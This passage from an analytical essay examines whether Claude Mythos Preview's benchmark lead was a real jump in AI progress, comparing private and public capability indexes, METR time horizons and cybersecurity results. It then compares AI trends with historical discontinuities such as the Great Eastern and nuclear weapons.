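These ratios describe the same advance, but a later breakpoint gives a larger ratio. Suppose the trend is 14 points a year and a new model lands 6 points above it. A line that leaves the trend two months before the model has to climb at 50 points a year to reach it, which gives a ratio of 3.6. A line that leaves the trend a year before the model has to climb at 20 points a year, which gives a ratio of 1.4.

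Whether the ratio is above or below 2 therefore depends on the breakpoint. With only one model above the old trend, the ratio also can't show whether there was a single jump or a lasting change of pace. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check whether the ratio stayed roughly stable. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This tests whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, in which case the bend would mean little. The card gives no figures for this second check.

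Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because a different but equally reasonable set could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it was already tracking and noted that this was also a choice. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated, but denied that AI had doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the staff involved, who attributed the gains to human research done without much help from AI. This evidence is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic shared the details of the research with only a few external reviewers.

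Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than they first seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an idea a person had specified.

Anthropic also argued that Mythos Preview couldn't have sped up the research that produced it, so if AI caused the bend, earlier models must have done so. This rules out Mythos Preview as a cause, but not the earlier models.

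Finally, Anthropic argued that the fourfold uplift its technical staff estimated for Mythos Preview doesn't make research four times as fast, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

If the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies that a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the factor at about 1.75. Under the same assumption, his estimate implies that an uplift of less than sixfold would be enough to double the pace. Anthropic's conclusion holds on either estimate, but by a much smaller margin on Greenblatt's.

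A simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's next release, attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. That release, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and was almost exactly on the old trend. If Anthropic had found a way to improve all its models faster, Opus 4.7 should probably have been above the trend too, though Anthropic might not have had time to apply a new method to it.

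### Five months ahead or eight

The system card for Opus 4.7 also makes it possible to state the jump in months. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its records up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above this line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it:

- months ahead = 12 × 5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 5

An online essay instead credited Anthropic with more than eight months of progress in two months. It multiplied the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the highest slope ratio to get 8.6 months.

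That figure includes the two months of progress that the old trend would have produced anyway, so the model would be 6.6 months ahead of the trend. The figure also relies on the slope of a fitted line, which implies a gain of about 11 points in two months. The author read a gain of only 7 or 8 points from Anthropic's chart. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, 8 points would have taken about six months, which puts the model about four months ahead. The essay's data therefore roughly agree with the five-month figure.

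### The same model against other trends

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published in May 2026, used the benchmark results in the system card to estimate Claude Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index. The estimated score was about 160.4, one month ahead of the trend for all companies, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed programming test with a better one and adding a few other benchmarks increased the lead to two months.

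Most of the difference between the one-month and five-month estimates seems to come from which models Mythos Preview was compared with. Converting Anthropic's private score directly to the public scale still gave a lead of only 1.6 months. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, but a rival's model from March had already reached about 159 on the public index. The jump was therefore larger for Anthropic than for the field. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about large language models, also considered Mythos Preview close to the trend.

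A lead of a month or two could also come from how researchers date models. *How good is Mythos?* used the general release date for every other model, but the announcement date for Mythos Preview because the public couldn't use it. If a general release had followed the announcement by a month, using that date would shorten the lead by a month.

The results on individual benchmarks vary widely.

| Measure | Compared with | Months ahead of trend |
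|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private index | Anthropic's own models | 5 |
| Public ECI, estimated | All companies | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| Public ECI with other benchmarks | All companies | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | All companies | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | All companies | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | All companies | 1.2 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | All companies | About 0 |
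| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | All companies | 7 (3 to 13) |

The largest figure, from SWE-bench Verified, is the least trustworthy. The best scores on that benchmark had barely risen for nearly a year, so any gain looked like many months of progress at that rate. OpenAI had also found that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, often because their tests reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. The author suspects that it had memorized some of the answers, though Anthropic concluded that memorization didn't explain most of its improvement.

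### Cybersecurity

The same analysis pooled several cybersecurity tests and found almost no jump. Mythos Preview was about three weeks ahead of the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked so similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version partners received in April. Several of the older tests were also nearly saturated, so they could show little difference. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which require models to turn known flaws into working attacks, showed a large gap. The later estimate is therefore probably better, though its 90% interval is wide.

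All-or-nothing scoring also made one result look more sudden than it was. The UK's AI Security Institute designed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had already reached step 28 in its best attempt.

Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws, and it is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending.

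The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and reported four others that weren't real. As with AlphaGo, it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from a better system and how much from a larger budget.

### Time horizon

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, so the result doesn't show how large the jump was. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Going from 12 to 16 hours is about 0.4 doublings, which takes a little under two months at one doubling every 131 days. Two months had passed since Opus 4.6, so a horizon of exactly 16 hours would have been on trend.

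The online essay's figures implied a horizon of about 87 hours instead. That would mean the horizon had doubled nearly three times in two months, and METR's result can't rule it out.

### Whether the faster pace lasted

If Mythos Preview had begun a lasting change of pace, later models should have moved further and further above the old trend instead of staying about the same distance above it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives scores for three models on the same 11 evaluations. Anthropic published the later scores in its July system card for Claude Opus 5.

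| Model | Date | Private index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 158.3 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 154.1 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 155.5 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 |

From Mythos Preview to Opus 5, the top score rose by 3.8 points in about three and a half months, or about 13 points a year. That is close to the pace before Mythos Preview. At 28.8 points a year, the rate from Anthropic's earliest breakpoint in the table above, Opus 5 would have scored about 167, which is just inside its interval. At 67.4 points a year, it would have scored about 178, which is far outside the interval.

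The scores therefore look more like one jump of about five months, followed by a return to the old pace, than a lasting acceleration. The comparison is rough because the April and July scores come from different sets of benchmarks and Anthropic refits the whole index each time. Anthropic also saw no sign of further acceleration in the Opus 5 result, though it called the picture inconclusive.

The answer looks different for the Opus models alone. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the old trend, but Opus 5 was above it. Opus 5 came out less than two months after Opus 4.8 and scored 6.6 points higher, while the trend implied a gain of about 2. That put it about four months ahead of the trend, even though it barely improved on Anthropic's previous best model. If Mythos Preview led because of its size, the Opus line had caught up by July.

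Progress in cybersecurity also looks more like a single jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as developing attacks. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests.

The public ECI shows no second change of pace either. From March to September 2026, its top score rose at the same rate as it had since late 2024.

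## Comparing AI progress with physical trends in years

Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, and the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in ship size. Measured in years, the ship's jump looks a thousand times as large as the model's.

We can compare the two figures because the unit cancels when jumps are measured in years, even if the unit is badly wrong. AI Impacts noticed that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's 2001 chart of computing costs seemed to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. If every value is off by the same factor, the jumps in years are still correct.

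Years are also useful for planning. A law can take three years to pass whether it concerns ships or AI, so a jump in years shows how much preparation time people have lost. This stops being informative after a few decades. Nobody in 1942 was planning centuries ahead, so a jump of 300 years would have left people as unprepared as one of 6,800 years.

Expressing a jump in years doesn't cancel out the spacing of the index or the speed of the earlier trend. Stretching the top of the scale, for example, can turn a three-year jump into a 50-year one.

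### Why fast trends rarely show large jumps

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, a jump puts it this far above its trend:

- factor above the trend = (1 + yearly growth)^(jump in years)

If a trend grows 1% a year, a 100-year jump multiplies it by 2.7. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts reports, would be 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A model that made this jump from a 16-hour horizon would have a horizon of about two million years. A 100-year jump would multiply the horizon by about 10⁹⁰.

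The table shows how long some historical increases would take at the pace of time horizons, before subtracting the time since the previous record.

| Record | Increase over previous record | Jump on its own exponential trend | Time needed at one doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, energy per kg | 2,400 times | 6,800 years | 3.7 years |
| *Great Eastern*, tonnage | 6 times | 416 years | 10 months |
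| Pyramid of Djoser, height | 4.8 times | 8,500 years | 9 months |
| Superconductor of 1987, temperature | 2.7 times | 33 years | 6 months |

If a model's time horizon rose overnight by the same factor as the power of explosives did in 1945, it would go from 16 hours to almost 20 years of full-time work. Under AI Impacts' method, the jump would count as less than four years of progress at the previous rate, which is too small to report.

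The same thing can happen within a single physical series. AI Impacts estimates that argon flashes, a very bright light source from 1943, were roughly 1,000 years ahead of the trend in light intensity, although it doesn't consider the jump robust. Intensity had been growing by about half a percent a year, so 1,000 years of progress was roughly a 150-fold increase. Over the next 65 years, intensity grew by an average of 90% a year. At that rate, a 150-fold increase takes about eight years, so the same increase a few decades later would not have counted as a jump.

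This weakens some of the evidence that technology usually progresses smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years on any of three measures, and AI Impacts found none in telecommunications either. Both fields improved by many powers of ten, so very large leaps could have gone unreported.

Speed has the opposite effect when a fast trend begins. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. This is partly because the method compares the first record at the new pace with the old, slower trend. AI is already on a fast trend, so an absence of ten-year jumps is very weak evidence that its progress is smooth.

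### Trends only a few years long

The physical series are much longer than the AI ones. AI Impacts has 100 years of land speed records, 110 years of superconducting temperatures and 80 years of particle accelerator energies. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, and the ECI is reliable only from 2023.

The *Great Eastern*'s jump was about twice as long as the 218-year trend behind it, and the nuclear jump was about six times as long as its trend. A 100-year jump on the ECI would be more than 25 times as long as its reliable record. Even a ten-year jump would be longer relative to its trend than the *Great Eastern*'s.

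Small errors in the slope are tolerable. Refitting Ho and colleagues' index with different benchmarks usually changed the yearly gain by no more than about a fifth, which would turn a ten-year jump into one of 8.4 to 12.6 years.

It is harder to know whether the past few years of AI progress are typical. The land speed record did not rise for 12 years from 1909, for 24 from 1939 and for 27 from 1970. Someone with data from only the early 1940s would have seen no progress, so any later record would have been infinitely many years ahead of the trend. With data from only 1964 and 1965, they would have expected the record to rise by another 164 mph every year.

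AI has already progressed at more than one pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well several curves fitted four measures, using data from 2023 onward. On three of them, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizons, the best fit gave reasoning models their own straight line. That line started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. An advance that takes one year at the reasoning models' pace would therefore take two or three at the other models' pace. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data don't settle which trend a new model should be compared with.

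### Jumps that come from spending

In an online discussion held when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, one participant imagined a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It had been running for five years, would finish the next day, and cost about $1 trillion. That is 10,000 times the cost of existing projects, but because AI training compute was growing so quickly, the participant calculated that it would be a jump of slightly under four years. By AI Impacts' standards, that is not even a moderate jump.

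The assumed growth rate affects the answer, but not enough to change the conclusion. The participant's figure implies a doubling about every three and a half months. Discover Magazine's *AI Machines Have Beaten Moore's Law Over the Last Decade* reports a doubling time of about six months, which gives 6.6 years. Fivefold annual growth gives 5.7 years.

The imagined project would still be remarkable. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate of how capability rises with compute, 10,000 times as much compute would add about 1.5 units in a single release. That is nearly one and a half times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though at its usual pace the frontier would advance that far in less than three years.

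The participants also disagreed about whether a jump caused by spending should count. One argued that spending more to move along a known trend is very different from a technological breakthrough. Researchers can estimate how much anyone could plausibly spend, and so judge in advance how likely such a jump is. The other replied that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps came from sudden increases in spending. The first accepted this and said it made a jump in AI less likely, because a sudden increase in AI investment seemed unlikely soon.

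The historical record contains such cases. AI Impacts puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Nuclear weapons also depended on newly discovered physics, so money alone doesn't explain them. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years.

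Researchers who use history to estimate how often jumps occur have to apply the same rule to AI and physical trends. Leaving out jumps caused by spending in AI while keeping them in the physical record would make AI progress look smoother than it is. It seems better to count every jump and record its cause separately.

A jump in spending also needn't produce an equal jump in results. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the previous largest language model, which Microsoft had introduced four months earlier. The record size had grown about elevenfold over the preceding year or so, which puts GPT-3 seven or eight months ahead of the trend in size. But there was no obvious jump in how well it predicted text. One participant objected that text prediction might be the wrong measure, because a model could be on trend there and still jump ahead in a skill that matters more,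 such as reasoning or writing code.

### Other ways to state the size of a jump

Counting doublings removes time from the comparison. Nuclear weapons were about 11 doublings above the previous record, the *Great Eastern* 2.6 and the Pyramid of Djoser 2.3. But AI time horizons usually double three times a year, so an ordinary year of progress would count as a bigger jump than the pyramid. Subtracting the doublings expected from the trend solves this. A larger problem is that doublings require a ratio scale, so they can be counted for minutes and tons but not for the ECI.

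Another option is to compare a jump with how far records usually fall from the trend. Grace remarks that chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program only four years ahead of the trend is "eye-catching", while a much longer lead in a noisy series might not be unusual. AI Impacts already makes this kind of judgment informally when it labels a jump "robust".

Comparing a jump with the usual scatter around a trend requires only an interval scale, and the speed of the trend doesn't matter. But there must be enough earlier records to show how much scatter is usual. Suppose eight earlier records have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around a straight line, and a new model lands 6 points above the line, or four standard deviations. With so few records, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, if the scatter follows a bell curve. The model could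 then be fewer than two standard deviations above the line or more than six.

**Lead over the nearest rival.** The time a rival takes to match a new record is the gap between two observed dates, so measuring it requires only an ordinal scale of capability. This measure can rank jumps very differently from other measures. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, but it took more than forty years for anyone to build a ship longer than the *Great Eastern*. By this measure, the *Great Eastern* was a jump about ten times as large as the bomb, largely because several governments wanted the bomb and there was little demand for a ship that size.

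A lead over rivals is the most relevant measure for someone worried that one company or country will gain a decisive advantage. The measure's main drawback is that nobody knows how long a lead is until a rival catches up. It also misses any jump that several developers make together.

**Progress per unit of effort.** Suppose an index rises 10 points a year while the industry spends $1 billion a year on research, then rises 20 points in a year when spending doubles. The index made two years of progress in that year at the earlier yearly rate, but it still rose 10 points per $1 billion spent.

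Effort is hard to measure, particularly for older technologies, and the rate of progress depends on whether we count effort in absolute amounts or in multiples. The ECI's frontier gains about 14 points a year while training compute grows about fivefold, so progress per operation falls each year while progress per fivefold increase in compute stays steady. Measuring progress per unit of effort instead of per year still requires an interval scale for capability, because it changes only the denominator.

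| Measure | Scale needed for capability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Years ahead of trend | Interval, or ratio for an exponential trend | Hides large leaps in fast trends |
| Doublings beyond the trend | Ratio | Doesn't work on most capability indexes |
| Distance compared with usual scatter | Interval | Needs many earlier records |
| Observed lead over nearest rival | Ordinal | Known only afterward |
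| Progress per unit of effort | Interval | Effort is poorly recorded |

For AI, the observed lead is the safest of these measures, because it depends least on how an index spaces the models. Comparing a jump with the usual scatter would be the best test of whether it was surprising, but the series are still too short to do this well.

### What a composite technology index looks like

Most of AI Impacts' physical series track one quantity, whereas an AI capability index combines many. A closer comparison is the long composite series for computing in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which tracks the performance of 253 devices from manual arithmetic to the personal computers and supercomputers of 2006.

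Nordhaus's index sets manual calculation at 1. A person has one unit of computing power if they can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. No single test covers the whole period, so he linked several. For machines before about 1944, he mostly used the time needed for addition. For later ones, he used formulas that included memory and other features. For modern computers, he used benchmarks that measure speed on tasks such as compressing files and playing chess.

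Computing power rose about 2 trillion times between 1850 and 2006. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion after inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages. All three measures improved by around 20% a year on average, but most of the improvement came after a break in the trend, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944. Before then, computing productivity rose by around 3% a year, roughly as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy.

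The series also shows how a fast trend hides a leap. The typical machine of the 1940s was 94 times as powerful as the typical machine of 1900 to 1939. At the earlier rate of about 4% a year, that puts it roughly 90 years ahead of the trend. The typical machine of the 1990s was 268 times as powerful as that of the 1980s, a larger leap in a shorter time, but it was only about eight years ahead because computing power had been growing by some 30% a year since the 1940s. (These figures compare typical machines rather than records, so they are rougher than AI Impacts' estimates.)

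Nordhaus knew that his index was far from ideal. A proper one would weight each task by its economic importance, but nobody had the data. For example, one widely used benchmark included quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics that few home users need a computer for.

Different benchmarks also gave different rates of progress. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 computers, released over 11 months. The logarithms of the two scores had a correlation of 0.96, yet one benchmark showed improvement of 38% a year and the other 24%. If both trends continued, an advance equal to one year of progress on the first would equal about 19 months on the second. Two AI indexes could likewise rank models in nearly the same order but show different rates of progress.

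To check whether errors had built up along the chain, he had a colleague time a modern personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, the kind of work the earliest machines did. This direct test found the computer to be 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion in the index. At the average growth rate, the difference equals about nine months of progress in a span of more than 150 years.

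AI researchers can't easily compare old and new models on a single benchmark, because new models soon reach the maximum score, whereas there is no maximum score for how fast a computer adds numbers. The ECI therefore relies on models tested on more than one benchmark to link scores all the way from the oldest models to the newest.

### Rebuilding the historical record

A fairer comparison with AI would use composite measures for physical technologies too. A composite for ships might combine size, speed and cost. The *Great Eastern* would probably stand out much less on this measure, because it couldn't match the speed of similar vessels and rarely had enough passengers or cargo.

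Combining several measures can also show progress that a single record misses. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so the record for crossing speed didn't reflect this progress. An index that included both speed and range would have shown aircraft improving long before they overtook ships.

Composites wouldn't necessarily be smooth. Grace expected jumps in narrow trends to average out in broader ones, but noticed that a fast-growing technology can produce a sudden bend when it overtakes an older one, as rockets did in the altitude record. One forecaster who judged 50 technologies by eye found big jumps in about a quarter of both the broad fields and the narrower ones. This is only weak evidence about composites, because it rests on one person's impressions and a broad field contains more technologies that could jump.

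Researchers would also have to choose weights. *Progress of computing* (2023) cites earlier work on telecommunications in which the measured fall in prices depended on the index's weights. For nuclear weapons, energy per kilogram rose 2,400-fold, while energy per dollar fell by about a third on AI Impacts' rough figures. An index that weighted the two equally, using their geometric mean, would have risen 39-fold.

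The size of that jump in years depends on how fast explosives had been getting cheaper. If their cost had been constant, the jump would be about 6,400 years, almost as large as before, because a constant cost slows the trend as well as shrinking the leap. If energy per dollar had been improving by 1% a year, the jump would be about 660 years. Anyone rebuilding the record should therefore choose the components and weights before looking for jumps, then check how much the results change under other reasonable choices.
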